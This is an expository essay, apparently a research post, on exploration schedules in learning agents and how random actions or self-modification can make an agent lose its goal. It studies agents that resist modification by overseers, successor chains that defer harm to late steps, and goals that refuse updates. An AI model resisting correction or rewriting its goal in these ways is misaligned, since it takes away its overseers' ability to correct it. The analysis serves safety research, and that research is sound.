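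Leike's positive results concern *asymptotic optimality*, which requires the value of the agent's policy to converge to that of the optimal policy. He proves it for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. In the example, each draw has a 1% chance of selecting the environment where B gives 3, so the agent has about a 63% chance of trying B within 100 draws and a 99% chance within 500. The randomness comes from the agent's uncertainty, so nobody has to set an exploration rate.

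Asymptotic optimality is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it compares policies only from the present situation onward. If pressing B really did end all reward, every policy would be worth 0 afterward, and the agent would count as optimal despite having pressed it. An agent's *regret* is the amount by which its total reward falls short of the optimal policy's. Leike shows that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, but has to assume that the agent can recover from mistakes.

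### The harmonic-sum condition

If an agent explores at a set rate ε_t, exploration should become rare because it reduces utility, but the rate must not fall too fast. When pressing red yields a benefit only some of the time, a few trials can mislead the agent, so it has to press red infinitely often to be sure of learning the truth in the limit.

The two Borel–Cantelli lemmas from probability theory settle when this happens:

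- If ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … is finite, then with probability 1 the agent explores only finitely often.
- If the sum is infinite and the exploration steps are independent of one another, then with probability 1 the agent explores infinitely often.

The lemma about finite sums follows from the expected number of exploration steps after step n, which is ε_{n+1} + ε_{n+2} + …. If the whole sum is finite, this expected number shrinks to zero as n grows. The chance of at least one exploration step after n can't exceed it, so that chance shrinks to zero too. The proof doesn't need the exploration steps to be independent, because expected numbers add up either way.

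The lemma about infinite sums does need it. If the steps are independent, the chance of no exploration between steps n and m is the product

(1 − ε_n)(1 − ε_{n+1}) … (1 − ε_m).

Because 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x), this product is at most e^(−(ε_n + … + ε_m)). If the sum grows without limit as m increases, the bound goes to zero, so the agent is certain to explore again after any step n.

The conclusion can fail if the agent's decisions to explore at different steps are not independent. Suppose an agent draws a single number u uniformly between 0 and 1 before it starts, and explores at step t whenever u is less than 1/t. It explores at step t with probability 1/t, and these probabilities add up to infinity. But if u = 0.02, the agent explores at the first 49 steps and never again.

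For independent steps, then, the agent explores infinitely often exactly when the exploration rates add up to infinity. This is the *harmonic-sum condition*, named after the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which satisfies it. The following table compares three rates.

| Exploration rate | Expected exploration steps in the first million | Chance of ever exploring after that | Does the rate fall to zero? |
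|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 14.4 | 1 | yes |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | about one in a million | yes |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | no |

The rate 1/t² fails the condition, and in practice the agent stops exploring almost immediately. At a constant rate of 0.01 the agent keeps exploring, but its expected loss from random actions does not shrink over time. The rate 1/t avoids both problems, at least in the limit. If each exploration step picks one of two buttons by a coin toss, the probability of a random red press at step t is 1/(2t), and these probabilities still add up to infinity.

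An agent can be certain to explore infinitely often and still explore rarely. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, it has an even chance of getting from step t to step 2t without exploring, and it needs about 10⁴³ steps to reach an expected total of 100 exploration steps. A rate of 1/√t also falls to zero, but it gives about 2,000 exploration steps in the first million.

### What logical inductors can learn about rare actions

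*Probabilistic Tiling* notes that the good properties of logical inductors carry over only to actions whose probabilities add up to infinity. The exact form of the earlier result about feedback, a theorem called *Unbiasedness From Feedback*, shows where such a condition comes from. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence of sentences that someone can write down efficiently and that the inductor's theory can each prove or disprove. Let Tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 otherwise, and let Pᵢ(φᵢ) be the inductor's probability for φᵢ on day i. Then, given some weights w₁, w₂, …, the average error

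[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − T₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − Tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

tends to zero as n grows, provided that:

- each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to infinity;
- an efficient rule can calculate the weights from the inductor's prices, and they vary continuously with those prices;
- the sentences with non-zero weight are far enough apart for an efficient program to find out whether each one is true before the inductor has to judge the next.

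If the weights had a finite sum, early errors would permanently affect the average. With weights of 1/t², the first day has about 61% of the total weight, however long the inductor runs. Even if the inductor made no further errors, the average would stay at about 61% of the first day's error. With weights of 1/t, the first day's share is 7% after a million days and continues to fall.

Similar reasoning applies to actions, although the theorem isn't about them. Suppose the inductor's prices imply that red pays half the time, when it always pays. A trader can profit by betting that red will pay, with the bet called off if the agent doesn't press red. If the agent presses red only finitely often, these bets pay out only finitely often, so the trader's profit is limited. The definition of a logical inductor rules out only unlimited profit, so it allows the mistake to last forever. If the agent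 keeps pressing red, the bets keep paying, so the price has to change.

The feedback condition also matters, because the agent may learn the reward for pressing red only when it actually presses red. If it presses red at 14 steps in a million, it has 14 observed rewards to learn from, no matter how many times it has considered what the reward would be.

### Counting visits instead of steps

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, face the same trade-off between exploring and using what they have learned. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, call a learning rule GLIE, or *greedy in the limit with infinite exploration*, if

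- it takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often; and
- in the limit, with probability 1, it always takes the action that its current estimates rate highest.

A *state* here is a situation that can recur, such as a robot's position in a building. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

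Some learning algorithms need only infinite exploration. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will act as well as possible afterwards, so its estimates can converge even if every action is random. SARSA(0) instead estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its random actions. Singh and colleagues give a small example in which turning right is best for an agent that never explores, by 75.8 to 74.9. If half its actions are exploratory, turning left is best, by 58.8 to 58.6, because turning right leads to a state where a random action is harmful. SARSA(0)'s estimates can therefore approach those of the optimal policy only if the agent's random actions die out. Singh and colleagues prove that under a GLIE rule, with suitable learning rates and a separate estimate for each state and action, both the estimates and the agent's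 behaviour converge to the optimum.

One GLIE rule explores in state s with probability c/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited s and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The probability depends on visits because a rate that falls with time could become too small before the agent has explored a rarely visited state enough. Suppose the agent enters a certain room only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. If the exploration rate at step t is 1/t, the probabilities of exploring in that room are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. The agent therefore explores there only finitely often, even though it keeps returning and the rates over all steps add up to infinity. If the rate is c/n, the probabilities in the room are c, c/2, c/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, so the agent keeps exploring there.

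The exploration steps are not independent, because what the agent learns on one visit affects when it returns and which action it then rates highest. Singh and colleagues therefore use an extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, which replaces each event's probability with its conditional probability given everything that happened before it. With probability 1, infinitely many of the events occur if these conditional probabilities add up to infinity, and only finitely many occur otherwise. The agent that draws one number in advance is no longer a counterexample, because once it fails to explore at one step, its conditional probability of exploring at any later step is zero.

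The rate can also depend on how bad an action looks. In *Boltzmann exploration*, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its estimated value and β determines how strongly the agent favours better actions. Singh and colleagues set β to ln n divided by the gap between the best and worst estimates, where n is the number of visits. With two actions, the agent then takes the worse one with probability 1/(n + 1), which is again a harmonic rate.

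Agents that explore less and less become slower to adapt if the environment changes, while those that explore at a constant rate can keep adapting but never behave optimally in the usual sense. Singh and colleagues also prove that some constant-rate rules converge to the best policy available to an agent that must go on exploring. They point out that this result is odd, because the proof requires the agent to give less and less weight to new experience, so in the limit it still explores but can't learn anything from it.

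Even infinitely many trials of each action aren't enough for some learners. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, instead of treating its actions as outside the environment. In a very simple environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the agent assigns to the rewards it has received, given its actions, tends to zero. No such sequence is computable. If the agent chose either action only finitely often, the sequence would be computable, so the agent must try both actions infinitely often and still fail to learn.

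This can happen because the variant also judges its hypotheses by how well they predict its actions, so a hypothesis that predicts actions well can gain weight even if it is wrong about rewards. Wyeth and Hutter show that a standard adjustment to the probabilities lets the agent learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether the unadjusted agent would ever choose one of the bad sequences, because an adversary chooses the actions in their proof.

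### Two wrong presses in a row

Suppose a door opens only if the agent presses red twice in succession, and the agent prefers green when it isn't exploring. It learns nothing about the door from pressing red once. At an exploration rate of 1/t, the probability that steps t and t + 1 are both exploration steps is 1/t × 1/(t + 1), or about 1/t². These probabilities add up to exactly 1, so the expected number of such pairs is 1 even if the agent runs forever. If the agent picks buttons by coin toss when exploring, the expected number of double red presses is 1/4, so there is at least a 75% chance that exploration never opens the door.

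By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, two exploration steps in a row happen only finitely often, although single ones happen infinitely often. A run of k exploration steps starting at time t has probability roughly ε_t^k. For such runs to keep happening, these probabilities must sum to infinity, and ε_t = t^(−1/k) decays just slowly enough. Overlapping runs are not independent, but separate blocks of k steps are, and the probabilities of exploring throughout a block still sum to infinity.

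| Length of run | Sufficient exploration rate | Expected exploration steps in the first million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/t | 14 |
| 2 | t^(−1/2) | 2,000 |
| 3 | t^(−1/3) | 15,000 |
| 10 | t^(−1/10) | 279,000 |

To keep producing runs of ten random actions, the agent has to act at random on more than a quarter of its first million steps. Even then, any particular sequence of ten presses would occur only about 0.01 times on average, since there are 1,024 such sequences.

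An exploration rate of 1/ln t, where ln is the natural logarithm, works for runs of every fixed length. It falls to zero so slowly that the sum of any fixed power of it is infinite, and it produces about 79,000 exploration steps in the first million. But it doesn't work for runs whose length grows with t at any reasonable pace. If the length at step t is ln t, for example, the probability of a complete run is about (1/ln t)^(ln t), and these probabilities have a finite sum.

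This limits how far exploration can justify the assumption behind the theorem on trust over k steps, which is that the agent can judge its situation correctly after another program has chosen several presses in a row. An agent that explores at rate 1/t satisfies the harmonic-sum condition, but almost all of its off-policy experience comes from isolated random presses.

### Trials in an environment that knows the policy

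Newcomblike environments respond to the agent's policy, so the agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from unlimited trials. In the earlier version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with probability q, the agent's own probability of taking only that box, and the second box always contains 5. If q is 0.9, the agent averages 9 when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both. It concludes that taking both is better and makes that its usual choice, so q falls to 0.1 and the averages become 1 and 6. Taking both still looks better by 5, but the agent now earns an average of 5.5 per round instead of 9.5.

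The trials correctly showed what each action earns while the policy stays the same, but the agent needed to know what would happen if it changed its policy. Bell and colleagues prove a theorem about learners whose estimates become accurate and who come to choose the action they rate highest. If such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, although always taking one box is optimal.

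Exploring forever is part of the problem here. Bell and colleagues also consider learners whose estimates are accurate only for actions they take infinitely often. Such a learner may settle on taking one box, because it can stop testing what happens when it takes both and keep a wrong estimate of that action. An agent that keeps exploring will discover that taking both boxes earns 5 more and give up taking one box, which is the better policy.

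An agent can also get stuck without being exploited. Suppose two players each choose *a* or *b*, and each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 if they differ. The other player uses whatever policy the agent uses. If the agent nearly always plays *b*, then a trial of *a* nearly always earns 0, and the agent can't learn from such trials, however many it makes, that switching to *a* for good would double its payoff.

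Some agents' policies never converge. In Death in Damascus, where Death knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of its random draw, the only ratifiable policy is to choose a city by a fair coin toss. An agent that takes its best-looking action with probability 1 − ε never does this once ε is small, so its policy can't converge. Bell and colleagues found that Boltzmann exploration reliably reached the right mixture in a similar problem if β grew slowly enough, but they also constructed a problem with three actions in which it almost surely never converges. In experiments with a version of rock, paper, scissors where a loss is ten times as large as a win, an agent with a constant exploration rate of 0.01 kept switching its favourite move, at longer and longer intervals.

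These failures occur because the predictor knows the agent's usual policy but can't foresee individual exploration steps. If it could, it would fill the opaque box whenever the agent was about to explore by taking only that box, and leave it empty whenever the agent was about to take both. The agent would then get 10 for taking one box and 5 for taking both, so it would learn to take one.

### Exploration that others can foresee

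This suggests making exploration unpredictable to the agent but predictable to its environment. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* does this with a logical inductor that chooses in two stages. After a short computation, the inductor selects a policy, which is a rule for turning the inductor's later, better beliefs into an action. A calculation that looks random to the inductor at the early stage determines the exploration steps, so each policy has a positive probability when the inductor evaluates it. A predictor with enough time to simulate the early stage can foresee both the exploration steps and the selected policy, and respond to them.

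According to the post, this solves the 5-and-10 problem, because the agent eventually learns what each policy earns. The agent also takes one box when a predictor can simulate its choice of policy, even if the agent could later work out exactly what the predictor did. This depends on when the agent chooses, since an agent that chooses too early has crude beliefs and takes longer to learn, while one that chooses too late already knows what the predictor has done and takes both boxes. The post calls the method "a dirty trick" and offers no principle for finding the right moment.

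Random exploration doesn't help when the environment penalizes exploration itself. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because it is exploring. If the agent starts out believing that crossing is dangerous, it crosses only when it explores, so the bridge blows up every time. More exploration only strengthens its false belief that the bridge would also blow up if it crossed by choice.

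The post also sketches an argument that agents with favourable starting beliefs will eventually stop crossing. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". Suppose the agent's theory proves C. The agent then crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up on exactly those crossings, so C is true. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem, it then proves C. The post's author was fairly sure of the conclusion but had not checked the proof in detail.

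*My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a later post, separates the two cases. If the troll punishes only exploration, a reinforcement learner that expects crossing to go well will cross by choice, get across safely and keep crossing. Only learners that start with low expectations get stuck, which is unfortunate but not absurd. The problem is troubling because the argument from Löb's theorem applies whatever the agent believed at first.

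### A trembling hand

An agent can also give every action a positive probability in its calculations without ever acting at random. In this method, called a *trembling hand*, the agent evaluates its options as if each had at least a small probability δ of happening by accident, then takes the limit as δ goes to zero. Suppose the agent is certain to press green and believes that an accidental press of red would be worth u. Its expected utility given that it presses red is (δ × u)/δ = u for every positive δ, so the limit is also u. Without δ, the calculation would give 0/0, which is undefined.

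A cruder remedy would be to have the agent ignore any action it assigns probability zero. But then it could never choose a good action that its beliefs had wrongly ruled out, and if they ruled out everything except pressing red, it would have to press red.

The trembling hand doesn't solve the cosmic ray problem. If the probability p of a ray stays fixed while δ shrinks, the estimate for taking the $100 becomes

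100 − 1,000 × p/(p + δ) → −900.

The accidents become so rare that rays again cause almost every departure from the agent's usual choice. The method would work here only if rays became rare faster than accidents do.

The method is attractive as a simplified model of an agent that has explored for a long time, at a slowly falling rate, and has learned what its actions do. It leaves out the learning, because an accident that never happens provides no evidence. A maximizer that only imagines accidents always outputs its best pair, so the first line of the tiling proof holds for it. It can therefore pass its goal to every successor while all of them remain wrong about the red button.

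## When a random action rewrites the goal

In the calculations so far, exploration randomized the agent's choice of button but not its choice of successor. If it randomizes both, the agent can accidentally hand control to a program with a different goal. Everitt and colleagues' model suits this case because each action in it combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy that will act next. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, and the next policy is optimal for that function. The agent can make any such change at any step. Real agents have less freedom, so a guarantee that holds in the model should hold for them too.

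### Three ways to score a self-modification

Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these utilities after multiplying the utility of the kth step from now by γ^(k−1), where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, the maximum total is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, which an agent reaches by getting 1 at every step. To score an action, the agent adds the expected utility of the next step to γ times the value of everything after it. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that calculate this sum differently.

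| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have by then | either its present one or the new one | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its present one | its present one | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present one | the one it has just selected | avoids harmful changes |

In the earlier chess example, the agent that gave itself a perfect score was hedonistic, and the one that might damage itself by accident was ignorant.

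The realistic agent keeps its goal if its first policy is optimal, and the proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy acts optimally but a candidate for the next step would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation positive probability, so this candidate has strictly lower expected utility than the original policy, and the agent does not choose it. The next policy therefore acts optimally too, and the same argument applies to each later step. Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer, stronger theorem is that all optimal policies make only harmless modifications, however they break ties.

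The guarantee covers only histories that the chain of policies produces. A later policy may act badly in situations its predecessors would never have brought about, and an exploration step can create such a situation. Suppose the agent settles on "press green, then run program A", and a coin toss changes the green press to red. The agent had reason to expect A to act well after a green press, but the theorem doesn't cover what A does after a red one.

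If the coin toss replaces A itself, the new program may have a different goal. If that program is realistic, the theorem's guarantee applies to the new goal, because the program judges all further changes by its own utility function.

### Agents that fall slightly short

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep this model but drop the assumption of perfect rationality. Their *bounded-optimization* agent takes an action whose expected utility is within δ of the best available. (They write ε instead of δ, but here ε_t is the exploration rate.) Their *bounded-knowledge* agents maximize perfectly, but use a utility function that is off by up to δ at each step, probabilities for the next observation that are off by up to δ, or too steep a discount on the future.

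The table gives the most utility an agent can lose from step t onward, measured at step t. The last column uses γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, so the maximum is again 100.

| Flaw | Upper bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices within δ of the best | δ/γ^(t−1), but at most 1/(1 − γ) | 0.001 at step 1, 0.15 at step 501, 23 at step 1,001, 100 from step 1,147 |
| Utility function off by δ | 2δ/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
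| Beliefs off by δ | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) | 18 at every step |

The bound for overly steep discounting also stays the same over time.

Only the bound for imperfect choices grows, and it grows exponentially. At step 1, the agent counts a loss of x at step t as only γ^(t−1)x, so it can accept a successor that will do enormous damage late enough. Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact with a chain of programs, each handing over to the next. With the figures above, the first 1,146 programs take the right action and all later ones take the wrong one. Discounted to step 1, the wrong actions lose less than 0.001 in total, so the first program is within its margin. But measured from step 1,147, the chain loses all of the 100 it could still have earned.

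A bounded-knowledge agent can't deteriorate in this way. It maximizes perfectly by its own standard, so the theorem about realistic agents applies and its successors maximize by the same standard. That standard is slightly wrong, but the error doesn't grow over time.

A steady loss can still be large. Suppose utility stops for good at the first bad observation. One action never leads to a bad observation and another does 2% of the time, but the agent believes that both do 1% of the time, so it is indifferent between them. If it always takes the risky action, its expected utility under the true probabilities is about 33, compared with 100 if it always takes the safe one.

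Whether the exponential result is worrying depends on why the agent discounts. If discounted utility from step 1 is all that matters, the chain has lost less than 0.001. Tětek and colleagues worry about the case where designers care about the long run and added a discount factor only to make the calculation manageable. Their bounds also describe the worst case, and they don't claim that every imperfect agent would do this badly.

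When δ = 0, their result reduces to the theorem about realistic agents, except that it holds only with probability 1. They consider this a correction to the original, but the two versions agree if the agent assigns positive probability to every possible observation, as both papers assume.

Tětek and colleagues limit how much utility these near-optimal choices can lose, but not how often the agent makes them. An agent that explores at random chooses badly only occasionally, but a single random action can lose any amount. Suppose an agent explores with probability 0.001 at step 1, and the random action would forfeit all 100 units of utility. Its expected loss is 0.1. An agent with a margin of δ = 0.1 could never forfeit everything at once, but it could always hand over to a program that goes wrong after 688 steps. Tětek and colleagues say the analysis would be significantly different for random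 errors, and leave that case to future work.

### The chance that the goal survives

Let q be the probability that an exploration step, if one occurs, rewrites the goal irreversibly. If the agent draws its successor uniformly from a menu of 100 programs, for example, and one of them has a different goal, q is 0.01. The agent then loses its goal at step t with probability q·ε_t, provided it still has it, so the goal survives N steps with probability

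(1 − q·ε₁)(1 − q·ε₂) … (1 − q·ε_N).

For q = 0.01, three exploration rates give the following results.

| Exploration rate | Expected exploration steps in the first million | Goal survives a million steps | Goal survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1) | 13.4 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about e^(−100) | 0 |

The only rate that gives the goal a chance of surviving forever is the one that fails the harmonic-sum condition. This is no accident of the examples. The inequality used earlier to show that an agent keeps exploring also limits the goal's chance of survival, which is at most

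e^(−q(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N)).

If the rates add up to infinity, as learning requires, this bound goes to zero as long as q, whether fixed or varying, never drops below some positive number. An agent that is certain to keep exploring is therefore certain to lose its goal eventually. If the rates have a finite sum, the goal can survive, but the agent eventually stops exploring.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. At a rate of 1/(t + 1) and with q = 0.01, the goal's chance of survival takes about 2 × 10³⁰ steps to fall to one half. The goal lasts this long because the agent hardly explores. After 100 exploration steps, whenever they occur, the goal has survived with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A slower schedule therefore delays learning as well as the loss of the goal. Survival also depends heavily on q. If half of all draws rewrite the goal, its chance of surviving a million steps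 at the rate 1/(t + 1) is about 0.001.

The calculation assumes that the chain keeps exploring for as long as it keeps its goal, but a random draw can also end exploration. In the earlier example with two buttons, the menu held a copy of the agent, a non-explorer, a red-seeker and a green-presser. If the agent draws uniformly from these four whenever it explores, and otherwise keeps a copy of itself, exploration stops at the first draw that isn't the copy. The red-seeker takes over at that point with probability 1/3.

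A random action may also raise the exploration rate. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes one where the agent can walk to a gold coin worth 50. On the way it can drink whisky worth 5, which sets its exploration rate to 0.9, and it then has great difficulty reaching the coin. The whisky doesn't change the goal, but if the rate stayed at 0.9 and each exploration step had a 1% chance of rewriting the goal, the chance that the goal was still intact would halve about every 77 steps.

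Q-learning is poorly suited to this environment because it values the whisky as if the agent could walk straight to the coin afterwards. SARSA takes the agent's own random actions into account, so it can learn to avoid the whisky. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses a smaller version in which drinking replaces the agent's action with a random one 90% of the time, whatever the agent's policy, even if it has stopped exploring.

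### Traps

The same arithmetic applies to anything that can't be undone, such as entering a *trap*, which is a set of situations that an agent cannot leave. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are sure to become optimal, from whatever situation they are in, in every computable environment. They prove that for such an agent, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent no longer gets recurring, recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. They call the second outcome incapacitation.

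The proof depends on the fact that the agent can never rule out a large reward for trying a course of action one more time. Suppose it tries some course of action n − 1 times without benefit and never tries it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the nth try and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it also stops trying in the second, misses the reward, and is not optimal there. An agent that must succeed in every computable environment therefore has to make the nth try, for every n. If each try has a probability of at least p > 0 of destroying the agent, it survives n tries with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

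The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't already offer nearly maximal reward forever, since the agent would then have nothing more to look for. A slightly weaker version applies to agents whose shortfall vanishes only as a running average, such as those that use Thompson sampling. It covers opportunities that keep coming up with positive frequency.

In this model the agent follows one policy throughout, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover an agent that replaces its own policy. But it adds to the calculation about goals because it doesn't depend on an exploration rate. An agent that plans its experiments carefully and never acts at random is in the same danger if it is to be optimal everywhere. Random exploration may not even be enough to make an agent optimal everywhere. Cohen and colleagues point out that exploring at a rate of 1/t can miss features of the environment that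 appear more and more rarely, like the seldom-visited room in the earlier example.

### Randomizing only what the agent does in the world

The simplest remedy is to let the draw determine only which button the agent presses. Then q is zero, and every factor in the product is 1. The agent should make the draw first and then choose the best successor for the action drawn, because a successor that suits a green press may not suit a red one, as the example with program A showed.

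This remedy requires a clean division between acting and self-modifying. The model has that division built in, but Tětek and colleagues note that there may be no clear boundary for an agent embedded in its environment. A Mars rover that explores only outward actions, such as turning its wheels at random, may still hit a rock that damages its computer. If such accidents rewrite the goal in one exploration step out of a million, and the exploration rate is a constant 0.01, the goal survives a million steps with probability 0.99 but a billion steps with probability of about 0.00005.

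An agent that excludes some modifications from its random draw also learns nothing about them by trial. In their work on updateless agents, Demski and colleagues address this by using stand-ins that look identical to self-modifying actions from the outside.

### Making dangerous draws rarer

The agent could instead let q fall over time. If q_t is the value of q at step t, the exploration rates ε_t must add up to infinity while the products q_t·ε_t have a finite sum. For example, if ε_t is 1/(t + 1) and q_t is 0.02/(t + 1), then q starts at 0.01 and the goal survives forever with probability 0.987. With the same ε_t, if q falls only as fast as 1/ln t, it still tends to zero, but the products add up to infinity and the agent loses its goal.

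The agent can now learn about ordinary actions, because it tries them infinitely often. But it tries a goal-rewriting action at step t with probability q_t·ε_t, and if these probabilities have a finite sum, it tries such actions only finitely often. To avoid dangerous actions, it must also know which ones they are, and it can't safely learn this by trying them.

Someone else may know, and in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) the agent can consult a mentor, who shows what he or she would do in the present situation. As with the goal, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is a product of one factor per step. The agent takes its proposed action if it has already seen the mentor take that action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks. As the planned length of the run grows, the share of steps at which the agent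 asks tends to zero, and so does the amount by which its total chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) contrasts this with earlier results in which only the *average* chance of catastrophe goes to zero. Such an average guarantees little, because if an agent explores at a rate of 1/(t + 1) with a fixed q, its chance of losing the goal, averaged over all steps, tends to zero while its total chance tends to 1.

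An agent that relies on help may need to ask for it often. Plaut and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of requests over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 requests in a million steps if n is 1, and about 534,000 if n is 10. The method also needs a measure of similarity under which similar situations call for similar actions. Such a measure seems especially hard to find for self-modifications, since changing one plus sign to a minus can reverse a program's goal.

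*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the agent an action that hands the current step to an advisor, and proves a regret bound for finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and stops deferring. Both methods need an advisor or mentor who can be trusted not to rewrite the agent's goal.

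### Keeping changes reversible

Losing its goal is less serious if the agent can get it back. Suppose overseers restore a rewritten goal with probability 0.001 per step. With q = 0.01 and a constant exploration rate of 0.01, the agent keeps its goal for about 10,000 steps on average, then goes about 1,000 steps without it, so it spends about 9% of its time pursuing something else. If the exploration rate is instead 1/(t + 1), the agent never stops exploring or losing its goal, but the share of time it spends with the wrong goal tends to zero.

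Leike makes a similar assumption about environments. In a *recoverable* environment, an agent that has followed even the worst policy until step t can switch to the best one and get back almost all the value it would otherwise have had, with the difference vanishing as t grows. This assumes the agent wants to switch, but a realistic agent with a rewritten goal doesn't, and Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk with such agents. The repair therefore has to work against the agent's wishes unless the new goal permits it.

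*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is about constructing goals that accept updates. It calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible (roughly, it gives the agent no reason to resist an update) and every agent it creates an incentive to build also has a recursively corrigible goal. This would deal with successors the agent chooses. But an exploration step can install a successor the agent had no incentive to build, including one that refuses all updates. The product formula then applies again, with q replaced by the probability that a draw removes the willingness to accept updates as well. If that probability is 0.0001 and the agent explores at a constant rate of 0.01, the chance of still being able to repair the goal after a million steps is about 0.37.

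*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests penalizing irreversible actions, once the agent has learned which actions are reversible or its designers have built in a rule of thumb. A penalty affects the agent's deliberate choices but not its random ones, so exploration would need a filter that removes irreversible actions before the random draw. Cohen and colleagues mention existing methods that take only actions that will probably let the agent return to its present state. If these methods have a fixed chance of error, q stays above zero.

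### Assuming that there are no traps

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. An agent with this assumption built into its prior, the probabilities it starts with, would explore without caution. That works if the assumption is true, but if it is false, the agent's confidence doesn't lower q, which depends on what the actions really do. An agent whose prior leaves out changes to its own program is in much the same position as the ignorant agent.

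Leike gives an example in which no prior helps in every case. In one possible world, the first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the second to a reward of 0 forever. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in, so any deterministic policy gets no reward in one of them, and tossing a coin gets half the maximum reward on average in both.

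A more cautious prior has the opposite fault. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing the second action at the start raises the agent's expected reward per step from 0.5 to at least 0.5875, so it explores. But if it tests the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the expected reward per step from testing again is at most about 0.455, so it never does. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given the risks of exploration. The agent avoids any trap that the second action might have led to, but it won't discover the reward if that action starts giving 1 at step 101.

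## The procrastination paradox, with and without random actions

A chain of agents can keep its goal at every handover and still never achieve it. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a certain button at any time. At each step, the agent in charge either presses the button or does nothing, and if it does nothing, an identical agent faces the same choice at the next step. The agent may reason that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have found an argument that someone will press it later. Either way someone presses it, so the agent sees no harm in waiting. If every later agent reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe this failure in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* and call it the *procrastination paradox*.

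### Too much trust or too little

The formal version uses the suggester-verifier agent described earlier, which departs from its fallback policy only if it has a proof, in its theory T, that the alternative is at least as good. Here the fallback is to press the button, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the next agent's choice is worth. Suppose T includes the axiom that everything T proves is true. The agent can then argue as follows:

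1. The successor's code shows that it will either press or have a proof in T that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
2. By the axiom, any such proof is correct. Whatever the successor does is therefore at least as good as pressing.
3. Waiting now is therefore at least as good as pressing now.

The agent needs this proof in order to wait, and the same proof is available at every later step. If every suggester proposes waiting, nobody presses the button and the outcome is worth 0.

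A theory with this axiom is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, but the inconsistency may not be what causes the paradox, because the informal argument applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough. Fallenstein and Soares also report that the paradox arises in almost the same form in the probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle.

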